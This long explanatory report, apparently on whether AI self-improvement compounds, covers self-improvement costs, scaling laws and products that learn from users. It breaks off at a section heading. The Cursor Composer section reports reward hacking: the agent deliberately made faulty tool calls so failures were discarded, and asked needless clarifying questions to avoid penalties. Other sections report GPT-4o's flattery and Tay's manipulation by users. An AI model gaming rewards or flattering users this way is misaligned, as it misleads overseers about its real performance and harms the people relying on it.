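Self-improvement is practical only if it doesn't use too much computation. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how many tokens agents use to improve themselves rather than to do their work. They gave each of two models a stream of 105 software tasks and a stream of 89 terminal tasks, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. The table shows averages over the four combinations of model and stream, and the total tokens used across all four.

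| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens (billions) | Share of improvement cost spent on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5% | 0.93 | None |
| One short note | 59.2% | 0.95 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness, which rewrites the harness | 57.1% | 2.55 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill, which builds a set of skills | 55.4% | 3.04 | 78.1% |
| RRSI, which rewrites the harness under restrictions | 54.9% | 2.73 | 93.6% |

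In the researchers' simple baseline, the model read about its failures after every four tasks and revised a short note of at most 2,048 tokens, without testing the new version. The baseline did at least as well as the three elaborate methods in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average.

Verification takes a lot of compute because the system has to rerun the agent on old tasks, often with several candidate versions. On one stream, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to recheck programs it already had, compared with 182 million for the tasks themselves. More than half of Meta-Harness's improvement cost went to versions that no later task used.

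This result may not apply to self-improvement in general. EvoSkill and RRSI were built to improve an agent on a fixed set of tasks before deployment, not to keep updating it every few tasks. The Huxiu overview reports that RRSI's developers found gains of up to 6.0 points over unrestricted evolution, and up to 4.3 points on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhang, Li and Wang also used only one order of tasks and say that repeated runs are needed.

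Over a longer stream of tasks, the savings could also make up for the tokens used on improvement. With one model on the 89 terminal tasks, Meta-Harness used 30 million fewer tokens than the short note to do the tasks themselves, but it used 578 million on improvement. If it had then stopped improving and kept saving tokens at the same rate, it would have made up for those 578 million after about 1,700 tasks. An agent that serves many customers could reach that number quickly.

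Faster checking might also help. ELITE, a system from November 2026, compares the code of several new versions and combines their useful parts without running each on a full set of tasks. According to the Huxiu overview, it raised an agent's score on the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took almost nine times as long.

The amount of testing needed to verify improvements matters particularly for compounding because small gains are harder to detect than large ones. Suppose two agents each solve about half of their test tasks. To distinguish a 10-point difference from chance with reasonable confidence, researchers need about 200 tasks per agent. They need about 800 for a 5-point difference and 20,000 for a 1-point difference. Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of tasks needed to confirm it. If successive improvements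 get smaller, as they did on AIDE²'s held-out benchmarks, a loop that confirms each improvement will slow down even if it proposes changes as quickly as before.

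## Scaling studies of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Scaling studies measure how much data or computing each further gain requires. Researchers train the same kind of model many times, varying the number of weights or the amount of data or computing, and fit a curve to the results. AI companies use these curves for planning, because a series of cheap small models shows roughly how good an expensive large one will be.

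Scaling curves plot performance against data or computing because a model doesn't improve just by time passing. A training run takes a certain number of calculations, and the result is about the same whether 1,000 chips do them in a year or 12,000 chips do them in a month. Calculating a yearly rate of improvement from a scaling curve therefore also requires knowing how fast the data or computing grows.

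### Power laws in pretraining

Most pretraining studies measure the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave it 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave it 90%, the loss is 0.11. The average over many tokens can't reach zero, since nobody can predict every next word. Researchers therefore usually split it into a floor and a reducible part:

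L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

C is the amount of computing, L∞ is the floor, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the reducible part falls.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The loss followed a power law in each input, with exponents of 0.076 for the number of weights, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for computing. With exponents this small, doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by only about 5%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the laws became influential because they held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could trust that spending more would keep lowering the loss.

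Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computing for larger models. For ten times the computing, they recommended a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) corrected this with more than 400 training runs, which showed that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the computing. The researchers tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computing as the older Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

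Developers now often depart from this rule because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model whose main training phase used 30 trillion tokens, or about 860 for each weight it uses to process a given token. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per weight.

Researchers are still revising the formulas. The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size and data. *Skaling* (2026) lets the two interact, which reduces errors in predicting larger runs by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Published estimates have been hard to reproduce, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that, with careful tuning, the laws hold even for models with a few million weights. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), researchers have no settled explanation for why the loss follows a power law. The curves therefore summarize results within a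 tested range, and a new training method could change them.

These scaling laws also assume a supply of new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla law assumes every token is new to the model, although developers often reuse data and get less from each repetition. Microsoft AI found that more tokens help little once a model has trained on all the unique content in its data. The company even removes independently written solutions to the same programming exercise if they are too similar.

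A system that learns from its own text interactions faces the same limit. It can produce unlimited text, but the amount of new information in that text would have to keep growing for the system to keep improving.

### How growing inputs produce a steady yearly gain

A power law can look exponential. If the exponent for computing is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing.

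If a company quadruples its computing every year, the reducible loss falls by about 7% a year, because 4^(−0.05) is about 0.93. This rate is constant, so the loss declines exponentially in calendar time. The table compares this company with one that adds the same amount of computing each year.

| Year | Computing, multiplied by 4 each year | Reducible loss | Computing, plus 1 each year | Reducible loss |
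|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 93.3% | 2 | 96.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 87.1% | 3 | 94.7% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 70.7% | 6 | 91.4% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 50.0% | 11 | 88.7% |

Both companies' models learn according to the same law. The first one improves at a steady rate only because its spending explodes.

The exponent of 0.05 is probably too low for the reducible loss alone. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to the total loss without including a floor, and subtracting a floor makes the remaining loss fall faster. If the exponents for weights and data were both 0.3, for example, the exponent for computing would be 0.15 (their product divided by their sum). Ten times as much computing would then cut the reducible loss by 29%, and halving it would take about 100 times as much. The reducible loss would still follow a power law, but halving it would take much less computing than an exponent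 of 0.05 implies.

The computing used in practice has grown even faster than in the example. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Part of that growth can't continue for long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the progress since 2018 to longer training runs, which may reach their practical limit of around nine months in about 2027. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is also growing more slowly, at 2.5 times a year. The top companies have outpaced this by taking a larger share of the chips, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total production within a few years.

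The power law can also be written as the growth equation dC/dt = kCᵖ, where C is capability, if capability is defined as one divided by the reducible loss and the system trains at a steady rate. When the power law's exponent is 0.05, p is −19. By this measure, pretraining is the opposite of compounding, since each gain makes the next one far slower. Other measures of capability give other values of p.

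Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same loss, so they learned more from each one. This finding favours compounding, but people had made those models larger, and learning doesn't add weights to a model.

### Fine-tuning and the amount of data

The most detailed study of how fine-tuning scales is still Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*. They took models with 1 to 16 billion weights and fine-tuned them to translate or summarise, using up to about 20 million examples. The following formula fitted their results well:

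L = A / (X^α · D^β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the floor, and X is another input, such as model size. Enlarging the model usually helped more than pretraining it on more text. Extra examples helped more with training all the weights than with training a small set of added weights, and enlarging that set had almost no effect.

Because the formula multiplies the two inputs, doubling the examples cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage in a small model as in a large one. A larger model starts from a lower loss and needs fewer examples to reach any given target. For compounding, however, it matters that the larger model doesn't get a bigger percentage gain from its next batch, and that its absolute gain is smaller.

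The researchers tested this on only a few model sizes, and the formula predicted some of the 16-billion-weight results badly. They also chose tasks in which the input largely determines the right output, so the exponents may differ for open-ended work.

Newer studies mostly confirm the general shape of the scaling curve. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of power law, in which the loss falls quickly with the first examples and then more and more slowly. An agent that collects the same number of examples every day would therefore improve only as much between days 10 and 100 as it did between days 1 and 10.

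Extra training can stop helping when the examples are repeated. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), which concerns models that search for relevant documents, notes that scaling laws based on fresh examples can't predict overfitting, in which a model keeps getting better on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

Fine-tuning can also improve one skill at the expense of others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions written by another Qwen model. Gemma 3 then got worse on every type of task outside mathematics. Qwen3 got worse on many but better on some, perhaps because solutions from a related model suited it better. A falling loss on the training task is therefore poor evidence that a model is becoming more capable overall.

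### S-shaped curves in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no natural loss to measure, so researchers usually track how many problems the model solves. This can't exceed 100%, and the curve has to bend. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the same kind of log-sigmoid that *EdgeBench* uses for hours of work, with computing on the axis instead:

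R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). In the longest run, a model with eight billion weights trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of this run, and it closely predicted the model's results in the second half on 1,000 problems kept out of training. This is a stronger test than fitting a curve to results that are already known.

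They also found that different training methods lead to different ceilings. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A larger model overtook the eight-billion-weight one using a sixth of the computing. The ceiling therefore depends on the model and the training method. Developers can raise it by changing either, but a model that continues training in the same way will approach its ceiling more and more slowly.

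The early part of the curve is more favourable to compounding. For the best method, B was about 2, so the gain at first grows with the square of the compute. In the growth equation this corresponds to a p of 0.5, and progress speeds up until the model has achieved a quarter of its total gain. This is probably because a model that succeeds more often gets more useful feedback. But the researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fits less stable. So their results don't establish that the real curve accelerated, and even if it did, the growth would have been quadratic, not exponential.

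Researchers in 2026 have often used a simpler rule, in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. This log-linear rule approximates the middle of the S-shaped curve but has no ceiling. Microsoft AI reports such gains over thousands of training steps, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports them for Meta's own model. Cheng and colleagues compared the two rules by fitting them to the first 200 steps of two runs and then continuing the runs to step 350. Both rules fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear rule, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off in line with the S-shaped curve. Under either rule, later gains take more computing than those in the middle of the curve.

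### Better starting points and faster training

The clearest evidence that earlier learning speeds up later learning comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of human games and then on puzzles. The models read and wrote only chess moves, and earned a reward only if they got every move of a solution right.

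Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a roughly fixed number of points, and that number rose in line with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data. A model that had seen more chess games in pretraining therefore learned faster from the same amount of reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a one-billion-weight language model pretrained on mathematical text.

This is a limited form of compounding. If developers multiply both the pretraining data and the reinforcement learning by a constant factor every year, the added data raises the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning by a fixed amount each year, and the number of tenfold increases per year stays fixed. The total gain from reinforcement learning then grows roughly with the square of time, until the scores approach their ceiling. The better starting point came from human games, so the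 experiment doesn't show that a model can produce one from its own practice.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used published results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from longer training with the gains from letting a model think for longer before it answers. Matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking typically took 10,000 times as much training. Ord argues that early reasoning models could improve rapidly because this kind of training started from a very low base.

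Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer starting from that ratio can increase reinforcement learning compute about 27-fold, or less than one and a half orders of magnitude, before it matches pretraining compute. After that, the total budget has to grow quickly as well.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's comparison rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Both points are fair, since Ord's ratio comes from a few models by one company and better methods can make old estimates obsolete. But even if cheaper computing lowers the cost of each tenfold increase in inputs, equal gains still require multiplying the inputs.

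### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning could stop producing gains much sooner if it only teaches a model to use abilities it already has. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability q of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

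Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. After training, it solves half of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the others, so its pass@1 rises to 45% and its pass@100 falls to 50%. The model is now much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it solves fewer of the problems when given 100 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues report that Yue and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of this kind in real models. Trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models solved more problems with many. This suggests that training mainly makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. Strozzi's self-training experiment had a similar result, with the original model ahead after 64 attempts.

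*ProRL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. According to Khatri and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion weights found solution strategies beyond those of the original model after about 2,000 training steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. On this view, other researchers had stopped training too early or used too narrow a set of problems.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. They trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts. Usually, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen3 rarely solved, Qwen3's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding code to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming contest problems.

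Over 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of different strategies Qwen3 used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model hadn't used in any of its 16 answers to that question. On one programming problem, 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used an efficient search method that none of the original model's answers had used. The original model might still have used it if it had given more answers, so this doesn't prove that the strategy was new to it.

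Giving a model more attempts cannot fully settle whether training created a new ability or amplified an existing one. Suppose a model has one chance in 100,000 of solving a problem, and training raises this to one in 100. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rises from about 1% to almost 100%. On a strict reading, the training only amplified an existing ability, but that ability was too unreliable to use before.

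Compounding depends on whether training on one set of problems brings harder problems within reach, so that the model can practise on those next. In the chess experiments, it sometimes did. On easy puzzles, training made the model more likely to play good moves that it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to play correct moves that it had almost never made before, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The larger models' success rate within 16 attempts barely changed.

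Progress on hard problems also depends on which problems the model is given. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from problems on which its every attempt fails, yet these are the problems most in need of new ideas. It proposes arranging the training so that the model works up to them. This can extend what a model learns, but further progress then depends on a supply of problems of suitable difficulty.

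Meta's results are more encouraging, since its model's success rates in one attempt and within 16 attempts both rose steadily during training. But Meta measured these rates on the training problems. For new problems, it reports better accuracy but not how often the model succeeded within 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are also too few to test the pattern that Yue and colleagues describe.

### Whether loss and accuracy understate progress

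Small changes in average loss can hide important gains. Suppose one token in every 1,000 determines whether a proof works, and a model's probability of getting that token right rises from 50% to 99%. The model now gets nearly all of these proofs right instead of half, but its average loss falls by only 0.0007.

Accuracy per step can be misleading in a similar way, because halving an already low error rate roughly doubles the length of task a system can complete. Sinha and colleagues argue that task length may reflect economic value better than single-step accuracy does.

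The choice of measure affects predictions too. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents in two video games, so their results are not about language. An agent's average game score was hard to predict from smaller runs. They then rated the agents with Elo, the chess rating system, by comparing their scores on the same game levels. The best rating rose by 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for every tenfold increase in computing, and predictions held up for much larger runs. On the usual Elo scale, a 224-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by 3.6, so a rating that rises linearly with the logarithm of computing means that the odds grow as a power law in computing.

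Measuring progress by task length instead of loss doesn't remove the need for growing inputs. If the error rate per step fell as slowly as the reducible loss in the example, doubling the length of tasks would take a million times as much computing. METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year, training computing grows by a factor of about 2.6 in that time. If computing were the only cause of the longer time horizon, the horizon would be growing with roughly the 0.74 power of computing. That is much faster than expected from the loss curves, but it is still a power law, and the time horizon would grow much more slowly if computing stopped growing exponentially.

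The objection therefore supports the claim that useful abilities can grow exponentially from year to year while loss and accuracy seem to flatten. It doesn't show that a system learning from text would improve exponentially with a fixed supply of computing and problems. That would require the system's own gains to keep making its learning more efficient. Large efficiency gains do occur. Meta reports that, after nine months of rebuilding its pretraining methods, it could match its previous model with less than a tenth of the computing, which is equivalent to about 17 months of growth at the industry's recent pace. If models did a growing share of such work, and each improvement helped them find the next, learning could compound even if each training run followed a power law.

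## Observations of deployed products that learn from users

Scaling studies fix the supply of training data in advance. A product in use receives new data every day, and more of it if improvement attracts more users. The hope is a flywheel, in which feedback from those users improves the product further. For this to compound, each improvement has to bring in enough extra feedback to speed up the next one.

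### How products change after release

Chatbots learn about a user mainly by saving text. Anthropic's Claude, for example, adds memories during a chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude takes this into account in the next conversation, according to SiliconANGLE, and the user can open the memory and correct it. Most of this learning in deployment helps only one person.

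Companies also retrain their models from time to time, partly on feedback from users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Each update involved new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the updates often combined many small changes that staff had tested separately. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has released new model weights within hours of collecting feedback.

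Anthropic and Google said in early 2026 that their released models did not learn continuously from users. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that deployed agents had a fixed set of weights. He doubted that continual learning was necessary and suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI safe. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he added that trained models are very good at learning within a long context. Asianet Newsable reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that after training, today's systems are "kind of frozen and then put out into the world". According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis also compared current AI to a goldfish, because what it finds on the internet doesn't change the model and is gone after the session. In 2025, OpenAI likewise described changing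 its models through separate updates.

A company could have changed its practice since then without announcing it, but Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, still treats learning after deployment as a future development.

Companies have reasons to keep the weights fixed. Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users could make it forget its earlier training. The site quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who warned that safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning after them.

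### Two early systems that learned from conversation

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay in March 2016. Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours, a coordinated group of users had Tay posting racist and other offensive messages on Twitter, and Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked, but PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay would repeat a phrase on request and then add it to its vocabulary. If they were right, Tay learned quickly but without an adequate check on what it was learning.

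*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements from LIGHT, a text fantasy game that the researchers built at Facebook and advertised to the public. A player and a model acted out two characters in a conversation, taking six turns each. For safety, the model chose its replies from a list the researchers had vetted. After each round of play, they retrained the model on what the players had written, assuming that an engaged player gives a good reply even to a bad line.

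The first model had learned only from conversations written by paid workers. The table shows how its accuracy changed as the researchers added examples from players. Accuracy is how often the model picked the real reply from 20 candidates. The last column is for a different model that writes its own text. The researchers tested this model but did not release it. Perplexity measures how poorly that model predicts each next token, so lower is better.

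| Round | New examples from players | Accuracy on players' conversations | Accuracy on paid workers' conversations | Perplexity on players' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 81.61% | 87.12% | 13.42 |
| 2 | 50,982 | 84.60% | 87.65% | 12.31 |
| 3 | 180,010 | 87.63% | 87.72% | 11.79 |

On players' conversations, accuracy rose by 3.0 points in each round, which is linear growth. But the second gain required three and a half times as many new examples as the first, so the gain per 10,000 examples fell from 0.59 points to 0.17. The third model was probably also helped by being tested on conversations from the same period of play as the 180,010 new examples. Perplexity fell by 1.11 and then by 0.52. The accuracy gain also shrank on paid workers' conversations, although it grew from 0.27 points to 0.78 on a version of that test set in unfamiliar locations. Shuster and colleagues saw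 no sign of a ceiling and expected more play to bring further gains.

They also hoped that better models would keep players in the game for longer and so produce more data. To test this, they assigned models to conversations at random and recorded how often the player went on to another conversation. Players did so 68% to 75% of the time, depending on the model, and training on players' conversations raised the rate by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7. If the rate rises from 72% to 73.3%, the average player has 3.75 conversations instead of 3.57, which is 5% more data. The feedback was therefore positive but very weak. Even if improvement were proportional to data, the next round would bring only 5% more improvement than it would without the extra data.

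An ordinary design change had a larger estimated effect. When the researchers gave players three ways to continue after a conversation instead of one, the rate rose by 3.3 points with the same model. Using a larger model lowered the rate by 3.2 points. Its lines were less often contradictory or off topic, but paid testers marked them as repetitive or boring more than twice as often.

The players' lines in the conversations were more useful for training than the models' lines. A model trained on the players' lines reached 86.1% accuracy on a validation set, compared with 74.0% when trained on the models' lines. Training a model on its own unfiltered chat would therefore have been a poor substitute for learning from users.

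### Cursor's code suggestions

The code editor Cursor has a Tab feature that suggests the next change as programmers type. They press the Tab key to accept a suggestion, so they give feedback in the course of their work without being asked. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025), a company post about its own product, describes how Cursor trains the model on these choices.

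In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to others.

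The training method needs feedback on the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version don't correctly show how to adjust the new one. After each update, Cursor had to release the model and collect new reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so this amounts to at least 25 million requests per update.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. This helps users concentrate, but the improvement came mostly from the model leaving out bad suggestions, so it is weaker evidence that the model had become better at writing code.

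The post compares one old model with one new one, so it gives no growth curve. Frequent updates don't imply fast improvement. At twelve updates a day, if each raised the acceptance rate by 0.1%, a 28% increase would take about three weeks.

### Live training of a coding agent

In March 2026 Cursor announced that it was using a similar method on Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a model should learn from real users because simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who uses it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. Each cycle takes about five hours.

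The company reports these changes for Composer 1.5, from tests that gave different users different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Comparing groups of users makes these figures more credible than a before-and-after comparison would. However, each figure is a total across updates, and the company does not say how many. It also plots a training score over successive versions, but without numbers. The published figures therefore don't show whether later updates added as much as earlier ones.

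A rising training score would be doubtful evidence of improvement, because Composer found ways to raise its rewards without doing better work. Cursor discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, which kept the failure from counting. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and spoils 30 of the 40 it would have failed, the training data show 60 successes in 70 tasks, or 86%, although the agent still solves only 60. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written.

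Cursor corrected the reward in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live use, because people who need their work done won't tolerate it, and each attempt works like a bug report. This holds for cheating that users notice and object to. But Cursor caught the excessive clarifying questions by monitoring how often the agent made edits, so it could not rely on the reward from users alone.

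The feedback may also slow down as the agent improves. Most users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects agents to take on longer jobs in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. There would then be fewer responses, but each would be more informative because the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

Composer's later versions don't show how gains from live feedback change over time. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model, with more pretraining on code and then large-scale reinforcement learning. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor attributes the next version's gains to larger-scale training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. Live feedback may have contributed to these models, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

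In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam gives a reason to expect gains to compound. Karanam co-founded Trajectory, which sells tools for training models on data from their use. Karanam argues that people ask a product for what they think it can do, and pull back when it fails. If the model learns to do something it could barely do before, they ask for harder things, and the model can learn from those. Users would then supply the steadily harder tasks that researchers had to arrange by hand in the arithmetic and text-game experiments. This could work, but Karanam presents no data on whether the gains grow.

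Karanam also explains why simple approval is a poor signal. Programmers tend to accept whatever a coding agent produces and discover several saved versions later that it broke something. Edits, undone changes and retries are more informative because they can show what the right result looked like. Much of what users teach a product applies only to them, which limits how much many copies of a model can gain by pooling what they learn. Karanam would train a model to stop misusing a tool if the problem affects every user, but would leave one user's dislike of a feature in the model's context.

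### Approval of a worse model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in tests. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days, starting on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

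OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and to how recent the model's data were. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured more agreeable answers.

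Two changes to a model's reward can together make flattery more likely, even if neither would do so alone. Suppose the main reward signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the reward, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change raises the share of the reward that favours agreeable answers to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, so training reinforces it.

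OpenAI's usual checks didn't catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those that decided the release measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, as one would expect if training had taught the model to please users. A test based on users' approval can't show that approval is the wrong thing to train for. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the test results and user feedback were positive. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

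An approval score could have risen exponentially during such training while the answers got worse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company as saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The feedback button records only a person's immediate reaction, so it misses cases where someone enjoys encouragement but later regrets the decision it led to.

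### Why product data rarely isolate the loop

To show that a product's learning compounds, a company would have to keep giving an old version to a random group of users and compare every new version with it. It would also have to use the same amount of feedback for each update and change nothing else. If later updates brought larger gains than earlier ones, the learning would be compounding. Few companies would want to give some customers an outdated product for months, and neither Cursor nor OpenAI has published such a series of comparisons.

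Without a control group, changes in how people use a product can hide improvement or be mistaken for it. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones, and users give it equal numbers of both, so its overall success rate is 70%. If it improves to 94% and 60%, and users respond by making 80% of their requests hard ones, the overall rate falls to 67%. Users who learn to write clearer requests can also raise the rate even if the agent stays the same.

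Rapid adoption can also make ordinary learning look exponential, as fast-growing compute does in pretraining. Cursor mentions 10- to 100-fold increases in the amount of text its models process. Such growth in feedback would be part of a compounding loop only if the model's own improvement kept bringing in the new users.

Companies also choose what to publish. Suppose a company tests 40 updates that make no difference, and one in 20 looks better by chance. It will have two apparent successes to write about and no reason to mention the other 38. Failures such as Tay and the GPT-4o update became known because they happened in public. There is no public record of an update that a company quietly abandons after a test.

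## Trends across model generations and the forecasts built on them

Outside testers publish results for most leading models, so there is much more public data on progress from one model to the next than on how any product learns from its users. The best-known measure of that progress is METR's time horizon, which has grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it hires skilled professionals and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project, so an employee who knew the code would probably be faster.

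An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this kind to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, d is how long the task takes a person, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when d equals h. If h is five hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 83% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks, and its 80% time horizon is an hour and a quarter.

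METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. Their success rate also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

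Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and an automatic score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons there were often much longer or shorter. Agents also do worse on messier work. In a test summarised in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code changes that passed automatic tests.

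### From seven months to four

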